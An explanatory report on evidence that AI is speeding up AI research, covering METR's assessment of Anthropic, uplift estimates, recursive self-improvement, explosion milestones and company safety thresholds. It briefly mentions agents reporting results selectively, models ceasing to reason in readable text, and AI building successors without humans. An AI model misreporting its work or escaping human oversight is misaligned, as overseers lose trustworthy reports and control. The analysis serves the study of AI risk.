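Anthropic thinks the main advantages people still have over AI are research taste, knowing which results to trust, and knowing when an approach has reached a dead end. It has tested a small part of this judgement using real sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems.

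Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a detour that delayed the work. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, did better than the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

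Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If Mythos's rates of 64% and 20% held in general, the researcher would have to choose badly more than two-thirds of the time for Mythos to give better advice on most decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence that the models are improving, because the older and newer models faced the same decisions.

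Choosing the next step in a session is also much easier than choosing a research programme. If a training run keeps crashing, a researcher may see within minutes that a suggested fix works, but it may take much longer to learn whether spending six months on a new kind of model was a good decision.

For its November update, METR tested models on work closer to a research scientist's. It asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task with no answer that a computer can check. But Newsroom America reports that METR now rates the evaluation design work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Designing a good evaluation requires a sense of what is worth knowing, so METR's ratings are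 some of the most relevant evidence available, although they depend on the opinions of one organisation's staff.

One reason Anthropic gives for thinking that taste won't hold AI back for long is that AI has often failed at an elusive skill for a while and then become good at it, as it did with explaining why a joke is funny. The comparison only partly supports this, because the internet is full of jokes and people explaining them, while researchers seldom record why they rejected an idea. A company may also wait months to learn whether a choice was right, and reinforcement learning works best when rewards are quick and clear. AI companies could solve part of the problem by training on records of their own research, such as the sessions that Anthropic used for its test.

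The other reason is that research may need less taste than people think. Ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI is already good at much of that work. On this view, a few people with good judgement could direct an enormous amount of automated research, and progress would be much faster even if AI never learned to choose a research direction.

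But scarce computing power makes taste more valuable. Automated researchers with poor judgement would waste a laboratory's computing power on bad experiments, and adding more of them would make the shortage worse. The few people directing them would also have to check their work. That could take much of those people's time if agents kept reporting results as selectively as the ones in Epoch AI's test.

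Taste therefore looks like a set of abilities that AI will acquire at different speeds, fastest where feedback is quickest. Models are already getting better at choosing next steps and designing evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with a permanent barrier. This doesn't show that AI will soon be able to direct a laboratory, because none of these tests tracks a decision for the months or years it can take to produce results. Matt Putz, who worked on METR's update, expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is this hard to check.

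## Whether AI has already sped up AI development

Tests of research skill measure what AI does when given a problem. They can't show whether companies are improving their models faster, because AI can take over much of a laboratory's work without getting the next model finished much sooner. Evidence of faster progress has to come from inside the companies. Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, which let METR examine its records in the autumn of 2026.

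### What the companies report

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

Engineers also merge more code. The number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026. By the second quarter of 2026, it was eight times the 2021–2024 level. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because line counts don't measure quality.

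Claude did some of this work only because the work now took so little effort. In April 2026, it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would hardly have given an engineer that job for four years, so what it gained was a more reliable system, which is probably worth much less than four years of labour.

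People can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become the bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

OpenAI described something similar in September 2026. Its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and they contribute code faster and run more experiments than before. The research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every human working day. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this figure measures how long agents run, not what researchers discover or how much models improve. A night of agent work on a failed experiment adds as much to the total as a night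 on a successful one. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such measures, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic's figures are unaudited and that the company published them days after filing to go public. Even so, the change since early 2025 is too large for generous counting to explain. It remains unclear how much this code has added to research.

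### From more code to more research

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used the eightfold rise in code to estimate Anthropic's labour uplift, which is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to get the same research done. Ryan Greenblatt explains in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that at an uplift of 4, a company would be just as well off if it lost all its AI but its technical staff worked four times as fast, in meetings as well as at the keyboard.

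Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps them only with code. In the simplest economic model of research, the uplift is then the square root of the increase in code, so an eightfold increase gives an uplift of about 2.83.

The uplift hardly depends on how well code can replace other kinds of research work. If researchers need code and other work in fairly fixed proportions, they spend more of their time on other work as coding gets faster. To produce eight times the code in only 17% of their time, they must code about 23 times as fast, and the uplift is 2.75. If extra code can largely replace other work, researchers spend 83% of their time coding, so coding about five times as fast is enough to produce eight times the code, and the uplift is 2.91.

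Other assumptions matter more. If researchers had spent 30% of their time coding instead of half, the simple model would give an uplift of only 1.9. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In one METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the estimate is very imprecise. That would cut the eightfold gain to about 4.4. Once Kwa also allows for AI helping less with high-stakes code, the uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. People also ask for programs they barely need when getting one takes almost no effort. METR gives the example of a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another.

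Kwa estimates a labour uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and acknowledges that some colleagues disagree. Research as a whole speeds up by less because it also needs compute. Greenblatt's rough formula raises the labour uplift to the power 0.55, so even an uplift of 2.83 would make R&D only 1.77 times as fast. Anthropic said in April that AI was still "well short of" doubling the company's pace of progress, which is compatible with Kwa's estimate.

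### What staff say about their own speed

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Greenblatt considered a labour uplift of 4 very unlikely.

In a randomised trial in 2025, METR found that software developers misjudged how much AI helped them. According to its page on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and took 246 real tasks from those projects. For each task, it decided at random whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the developers believed that AI had made them about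 20% faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date, because it involved the tools of early 2025 and developers who knew their code extremely well. The developers' misjudgement is more relevant today. They had done the tasks themselves, yet on average they were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI now cut task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, with an interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, AI cut task time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

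METR doesn't trust these numbers. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part left out some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Others ran several agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Most of these problems keep the largest gains out of the data, so the real speed-up was probably bigger than the trial measured. These problems will get worse as AI tools improve, since fewer people will agree to work without them.

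Surveys are easier to run than field experiments, but METR (2026) notes that they tend to show larger gains. It still considers them useful alongside other evidence. METR (2026) was more critical of the staff survey in Anthropic's February Risk Report, which it said provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing reply as negative.

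*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much the best internal model sped up their own work. By October, their average estimate had risen from 4 times as fast to about 12. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The rise probably reflects some real improvement, because similar biases presumably affected both polls, but neither number is very informative by itself.

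### METR's measurement of model progress

A more direct approach is to measure how fast the models improve rather than how fast people feel they are working. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most important attempt so far. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which the team used mostly to analyse data. The team neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

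The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI benchmark index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they rose afterwards.

| Estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| Analysis including all developers' models | 1.4 |
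| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The main result means Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how task difficulty is distributed, and using other distributions gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well.

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

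METR dated each unreleased model from the day it became available to most employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared and otherwise no change in pace. The newer internal models make a lasting change in pace more plausible, and they helped raise the estimate from an earlier figure of about 1.7.

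METR's overall judgement of about 2 also relies on evidence that it could not publish. Most but not all of the team agreed with the judgement, and METR said that a figure nearer to 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure. It is unknown whether progress on open-ended work has sped up as much.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. It thinks that factors other than AI probably mattered a great deal in late 2025, but guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration now. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

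So far, AI seems to have contributed mostly by helping people. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working entirely by itself could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though some researchers reported "signs of life".

The result surprised people who study the subject. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR's expectations are therefore less likely to have biased the result.

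### What Anthropic withheld

The redactions Salvaggio criticised covered most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, but METR could state its main conclusions and mark where a redaction mattered. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made the work harder to check.

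As a result, outsiders can check some of the conclusions better than others. They can fit their own lines to the AECI scores, as some have done, but they can't check the 80% guess, which is the part that connects the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't properly examine that finding either. Even full disclosure might not settle these questions. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure about it.

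Benzinga (2026) reported that in its August Risk Report, Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also drew on a private version of the report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in private was a speedup of just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling.

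METR also disclosed pressures on its own work. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Such an evaluator can still reach honest conclusions, but outsiders have to take more on trust than they would with an auditor the company could not refuse.

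### Other explanations for the steeper line

In a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that a similar acceleration has happened before. The pace of improvement of OpenAI's models on ECI roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to have caused this. Anthropic's pace showed no such change until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. That acceleration might simply be the effect of training reasoning models on a large scale, arriving a year or so later than at OpenAI.

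This is the most serious alternative to METR's conclusion. It fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, and it would explain why the acceleration looks smaller when other developers' models are included. The public scores can't rule it out. The main reason to reject it is METR's judgement that AI has since become the chief cause, and that judgement depends on the withheld evidence.

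An industry-wide trend can also speed up even when each company's growth is steady. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI was growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. The total sped up because the faster-growing company became a larger part of it. Similarly, a graph of the best models from any company can bend upwards when one company overtakes another. METR avoided this problem by comparing Anthropic with its own past.

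Another LessWrong commenter, dprkay (2026), had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform*. One large jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. If researchers needed ten weeks to learn to use the new model effectively, the pace after that would be 1.69 times the earlier one. dprkay guesses that the multiple was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently.

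dprkay also takes hiring more seriously than METR's 80% might suggest. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, two mentioned it, and another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the information that it was not AI. Hiring can explain an acceleration only if it has itself accelerated, however. A workforce that grows by the same percentage every year was already part of the old trend.

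Counting discoveries would avoid benchmarks. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, published in August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. No AI company controls such records, and a discovery is stronger evidence than a line of code. But AI companies keep their best training methods secret, so public records could miss the discoveries that make models better.

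A surge in one field also may not carry over to another. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, the company's effort to find flaws in important software, and that people now have trouble patching them fast enough. Better training methods usually take longer to confirm than vulnerabilities, which can be checked fairly quickly.

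### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Suppose METR is right, and AI has roughly doubled the pace at which Anthropic's models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that AI must then have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. The argument goes in three steps:

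1. Effective compute grows through more training compute or better methods. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so the methods must account for the whole acceleration. If they normally supply half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.
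2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiment compute. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, the labour uplift must be the square of the gain in methods, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Anthropic needs more and more labour just to maintain its new pace. After several months, the uplift must be higher than it was at the start. Cotra suggests about 10, while stressing that it could be substantially more or less.

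Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. This would speed up research more than having ten times as many staff, who would duplicate work and get in one another's way. Anthropic probably could not have achieved this uplift no matter how many people it hired.

The result depends heavily on METR's estimate of the acceleration. If methods normally supply half of progress and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, an overall pace of 1.4 times the old one requires an initial uplift of 2.7, while a pace of 3 times requires about 18. METR would not have been surprised by a pace close to either.

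The equal weights in the second step also matter. With Ho and Whitfill's weight of two-thirds for compute, the labour uplift would have to be the cube of the gain in methods, or 8- to 27-fold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which caps research output at double its present level, a threefold gain in methods would be impossible. Confidence in METR's figures is therefore a reason to doubt that scarce compute limits research that tightly, and vice versa.

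Cotra doesn't show how the third step leads to 10, but the standard model of research gives a rough idea. Suppose methods normally become three times as efficient each year, and the returns to software research, r, equal 1. After six months at twice the usual pace, a laboratory's methods are 1.7 times as good as they would otherwise have been. Each further improvement then takes 1.7 times as much research effort. If the extra effort has to come entirely from labour, the laboratory needs three times as much labour as at the start, so an uplift of 4 has to rise to 12.

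| Pace of improvement in methods | Uplift needed at the start | After six months, r = 1 | After six months, r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the old pace | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| 2.5 times | 6 | 32 | 14 |
| 3 times | 9 | 81 | 27 |

Cotra's figure of 10 is near the bottom of this table. If methods had improved at three times the old pace for six months, with r at 1, Anthropic's researchers would have needed an uplift of 81, but even the estimate from their own emoji polls is only 12. So at least one assumption must be wrong. The acceleration may be more recent or smaller than METR's main estimate, the returns to research may be higher than 1, or AI may be helping in ways this model leaves out, such as choosing experiments that use less compute.

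Kwa's estimate also suggests a lower figure, at least for the spring. An uplift of 2.83 would make methods improve about 1.7 times as fast, and overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. To reach 10 by October, the uplift would have had to more than triple in about five months. This is possible, because AI helps with more than code and the models improved a lot over the summer. But the only direct evidence for such a rise is the staff polls, which Cotra says agree surprisingly well with the calculation. The polls are weak evidence, because people can misjudge the effect of AI by 40 percentage points.

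Cotra's main point still holds, because on any reasonable assumptions the labour uplift must be larger than the speed-up in progress. The figure of 10 is much less certain, since METR's lower estimates are compatible with an uplift of 3 and its higher ones with an uplift of 20 or more.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

If AI is responsible for most of the acceleration, recursive self-improvement in Ord's broad sense has begun, because Anthropic's models are helping to produce better models noticeably faster than people would alone, and the better models help in turn. The feedback would also already be strong enough to be visible in benchmark scores, which many informed people did not expect in 2026.

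A doubled pace does not show that the loop can sustain its own acceleration, which would require progress to keep speeding up without faster growth in chips, staff or money. Over the past year, Anthropic's pace seems to have changed from one fairly steady rate to another, faster one. Either the early stages of an explosion or a single large gain from better tools could produce that pattern.

Outside inputs are also still growing quickly. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself would raise research input about 1.6-fold a year under Greenblatt's formula. Companies are spending much more on running AI, too. An OpenAI graph, as dprkay reads it, shows that a researcher at the 90th percentile of use consumed about $7,500 worth of tokens a day in mid-August, roughly twice as much as five weeks earlier. Some of the recent growth in AI's help therefore comes from using more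 of it, and dprkay thinks only a few more doublings in spending are affordable.

A rough calculation suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that it would if each extra point on ECI added at least 15% to research effort. Between March and October, Anthropic's staff raised their estimate of their own speedup from 4 times to 12 times. The best model's AECI score was rising by about 29 points a year, according to dprkay, or about 17 points over that period. Tripling over 17 points is about 7% per point, less than half the threshold. Even this figure is probably too high, because the calculation accepts the staff's estimates and treats labour as the only input to research. It also assumes that a point on AECI is equivalent to a point on ECI. But Ho's higher estimate of yearly efficiency gains lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would bring the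 loop close to sustaining itself.

Cotra warns that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress leads to superintelligence within a year. But according to the third step of Cotra's own argument, progress would gradually slow to its old rate if AI's help stopped growing at an uplift of 10, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while labour grew only as fast as Anthropic could hire. AI therefore has to help more every month even to keep the pace doubled. If the pace stays doubled through 2027 without chips or staff growing faster, that will be much better evidence of strong feedback than the first year was.

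## Which milestones would show that an explosion is starting

A milestone helps settle the dispute only if some of the competing views predict it and others do not. Under CSET's four models of automation, AI research could explode, fizzle out, be slowed by a few tasks that only people can do (the Amdahl's law model) or keep generating new work for people (the expanding pie). All four allow AI to write nearly all of a company's code, for example, so reaching that point was unlikely to change many minds.

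### What researchers said they would watch for

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) asked 25 researchers in August and September 2025 which milestones might show that AI was rapidly accelerating its own development. Eleven were current or former employees of frontier AI companies, and nine were at universities. The sample was not random. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, and ten of those came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations.

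The table compares some of their milestones with what AI had done by late 2026.

| Milestone named in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A time horizon of 40 hours | Unclear, because METR's tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours |
| 10,000 lines of correct code, enough to rewrite much of PyTorch, a standard AI programming library | Close: agents complete some programs that would take a person weeks |
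| AI trains a model with 7 billion weights almost unaided | Close: GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model from a vague prompt |
| AI invents a new kind of post-training and shows that it works on a model with about 30 billion weights | Not reached: the best new method in Epoch AI's test achieved 15% of the human gain |
| AI makes researchers ten times as productive | Disputed: estimates for Anthropic run from about 2.5 to 12 |
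| AI gets better at judging research ideas in unfamiliar fields | Some progress, on narrow tests |

The first three milestones concern carrying out well-defined work. AI came close to them, or perhaps passed them, within about 15 months, but the two camps still disagree. A milestone can also become unmeasurable just as it starts to matter, as happened with the time horizon. The participant who suggested a time horizon of 40 hours expected AI to reach it in the spring of 2027, after about five doublings of four months each. By June 2026, METR could no longer give a robust figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

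The next milestones are more informative. Fifteen of the participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce ideas in bulk. If AI learned to judge ideas well, one of the most plausible bottlenecks in the Amdahl's law model would disappear.

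Another participant would watch whether models' abilities become less uneven, or "spiky". A model that was about equally good at everything would have no weak skill to hold back its work on a successor. This is sensible to track, but it also concerns only bottlenecks, and good ideas could run out even if a model had no weak skills.

A researcher at a frontier company named three stages in the loss of human understanding. First, people can no longer tell how a model works. Then the model stops reasoning in text that people can read. Finally, it does things that it is unable to explain to people. These stages would be alarming, but they measure the loss of oversight, and AI could reach them slowly as well as quickly.

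### From research intern to successor

All four models predict an automated research intern, a goal OpenAI says it reached in September 2026. An intern that works under human direction might be the first step towards an explosion or just a useful tool.

OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would also have human supervisors, who could become the bottleneck, so reaching the goal may be less decisive than it sounds. An announcement that OpenAI had reached it would be much stronger evidence if the company also published how many hours of supervision the system needed and whether that number was falling.

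AI that leads research programmes would go further, because choosing a direction is at the top of CSET's ladder of tasks. Anthropic has published a related measure, the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and one drawn through those two points would reach 90% around January 2027 and 99% around April.

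Two points are a very weak basis for a forecast, but the curve will soon provide a test. If the share stalls at 60% or 80% for a year, the remaining work is probably of a different kind. It would then be important to know whether that work consists of tasks people are doing now, as the Amdahl's law model predicts, or whether much of it is new, as the expanding pie model predicts.

A still more demanding milestone is an AI system that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the probability of this happening by the end of 2028 at 60% or higher. A demonstration with a small model could come within a year or two. Frontier models may take longer because they cost far more and depend on the work of many people.

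Agents can already do part of this on a small scale. In PostTrainBench, they receive small open models and try to improve their performance through post-training. By April 2026, the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions post-trained by the models' developers. Clark doesn't think AI can invent radically new ideas yet, but argues that it may not need to, because most progress comes from routine engineering.

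A small successor would prove little, since AI can repeat an established procedure under all four models. A frontier successor better than its predecessor at research would be strong evidence against the Amdahl's law model, in which full automation never arrives. It would also count against the expanding pie model, unless the next generation needed people again. It would not show whether to expect an explosion or a fizzle. The third and fourth successors, and how long each one took, would be better evidence of that.

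Clark also gives a reason to watch for this milestone that is unrelated to speed. Suppose a technique for keeping AI aligned with human intentions is 99.9% accurate, and the errors compound each time one model builds the next. Accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. Real errors might not compound this steadily, and people or other AI systems could correct some of them. Still, successive models could drift out of alignment even if each was no faster to build than the last.

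The table summarises what each model predicts.

| Milestone | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A research intern | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A small successor, built by AI alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A doubled pace of progress | Yes | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| AI leads research programmes | Yes | Possible | Unlikely | Only familiar kinds |
| A better frontier successor, built by AI alone | Yes | Possible | No | Unlikely |
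| Doubling times that keep shrinking, with no faster growth in staff or compute | Yes | Only briefly | Only until human tasks set the pace | Possible |

No single level of research speed-up can prove that an intelligence explosion has begun. By Amdahl's formula, AI that did half of the work instantly would double the pace of research, and a larger speed-up would only require AI to do a larger share.

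A high level of labour uplift can still help predict when powerful AI will arrive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that evidence of a fourfold uplift at Anthropic would make him expect powerful AI much sooner. That is a reasonable response to automation arriving ahead of schedule, but we still wouldn't know what will happen once automation is complete.

### Thresholds in company safety policies

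A doubled pace is also the threshold that Anthropic chose for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The current version took effect on 8 July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress when two conditions hold:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research.
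2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating AI R&D, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic's public position changed quickly over the next few months. Its August Risk Report still put the speed-up below two times. In late September, according to Mowshowitz, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 put it at 1.5 times or more. In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

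METR published its review of the August report that same week. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's pace that the company had crossed it.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company expects its research to go.

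The first condition allows this because an expectation is enough to meet it. That is useful in an early-warning system, which should go off before the event. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and two honest forecasters could reach different answers from the same data.

The measured acceleration also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares the present pace with the fastest rate the company sustained before AI helped much. METR's main estimate of 1.9 compares it with the average over an earlier period. Brinsa notes that a relatively slow stretch before late 2025 may have made the later acceleration look larger. If so, the figure under Anthropic's definition would be lower than 1.9. The second condition is easier to meet, since it requires only that AI is a plausible cause.

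Other companies have set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two. A model reached the lower one if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reached the higher one if it was a superhuman research scientist, or if it cut the time for a generation of improvement to a fifth of its 2024 length and kept this up for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 also had two thresholds. A model met one if it could substantially accelerate AI progress, and the other if it could do the whole job of any Google team working on better AI, at about the same cost.

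OpenAI's higher level was the most demanding of these thresholds on speed, because it required the fivefold pace to last. But the Amdahl's law model allows even a permanent fivefold pace if AI takes over at least 80% of the work. None of the companies' thresholds requires progress to keep accelerating.

This is not necessarily a mistake, since a threshold in a safety policy is meant to prompt caution, not to settle a scientific dispute. If progress doubles in speed, a company has half as long to find and fix each new danger, whatever happens afterwards. A threshold based on pace also covers a case that METR criticized Anthropic's February Risk Report for overlooking, in which AI greatly accelerates research before fully automating it.

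The researchers in the Field interviews disagreed about whether such "red lines" were a good idea. One who forecasts AI progress said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. A benchmark score is easy to check but may have little to do with an explosion, while "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger but is hard to measure. Another researcher warned that a line set too early could block useful work and one set too late would be useless.

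Companies can also change the thresholds they set for themselves. Anthropic put three versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible in such a fast-changing field, but it makes a company's commitments harder for outsiders to know in advance.

### Doubling times that keep shrinking

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out a precise test for whether an explosion is happening. The best candidate is in the last row of the table. If each doubling of software efficiency takes less time than the one before, while research staff and compute grow no faster than they used to, something else must be causing the speedup, most likely better AI.

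The condition about staff and compute is essential because a company that doubled its hiring or its chip purchases could speed up progress with no help from AI. The compute total must also include the chips that run AI systems doing research. Otherwise, a company could move chips from serving customers to running these systems, and the resulting acceleration would seem to have needed no extra compute.

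Four successive doublings, each taking less time than the last, would be much stronger evidence of an explosion than one or two shorter doublings. A single shorter doubling could mean that progress jumped once and settled at a new pace, and a growth spurt could shorten two in a row.

However, an explosion could be well under way by then. Chan and colleagues' model, which gives a rough idea of the timing, starts at full automation with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. The table compares this with a laboratory that keeps its original pace.

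| Months since full automation | Doublings at a steady pace | Doublings in the accelerating case | Average pace so far, relative to steady | Pace at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 9 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 1.4 times | 2.3 times |
| 15 | 3.3 | 5.9 | 1.8 times | 3.9 times |
| 17 | 3.8 | 8.7 | 2.3 times | 9.0 times |

METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If an outside evaluator had a similar margin of error, an average pace of 1.2 times the old one could easily be noise, and 1.4 times would be barely detectable. The evaluator would therefore need about 12 months of data. METR's alternative analyses gave estimates as low as 1.1, and allowing for that much uncertainty would raise this to about 15 months.

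In this model, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months, so the warning would come two to five months earlier. Under the more cautious assumption that doubling the number of researchers only doubles their output, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last. Detection would then take roughly 15 to 19 months, and progress would become ten times as fast after about 23, which leaves four to eight months of warning. A weaker feedback loop would therefore be harder to detect but would allow more time to respond.

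These figures are only illustrative, since they assume that full automation begins on a known day. In practice, AI will probably take over the last tasks gradually, and nobody will know when to start counting. The past year provided a mild example of this problem. In the spring of 2026, Todd asked whether three months of rapid progress marked the start of an acceleration, and thought it was too early to tell. METR answered only in November, still with wide uncertainty.

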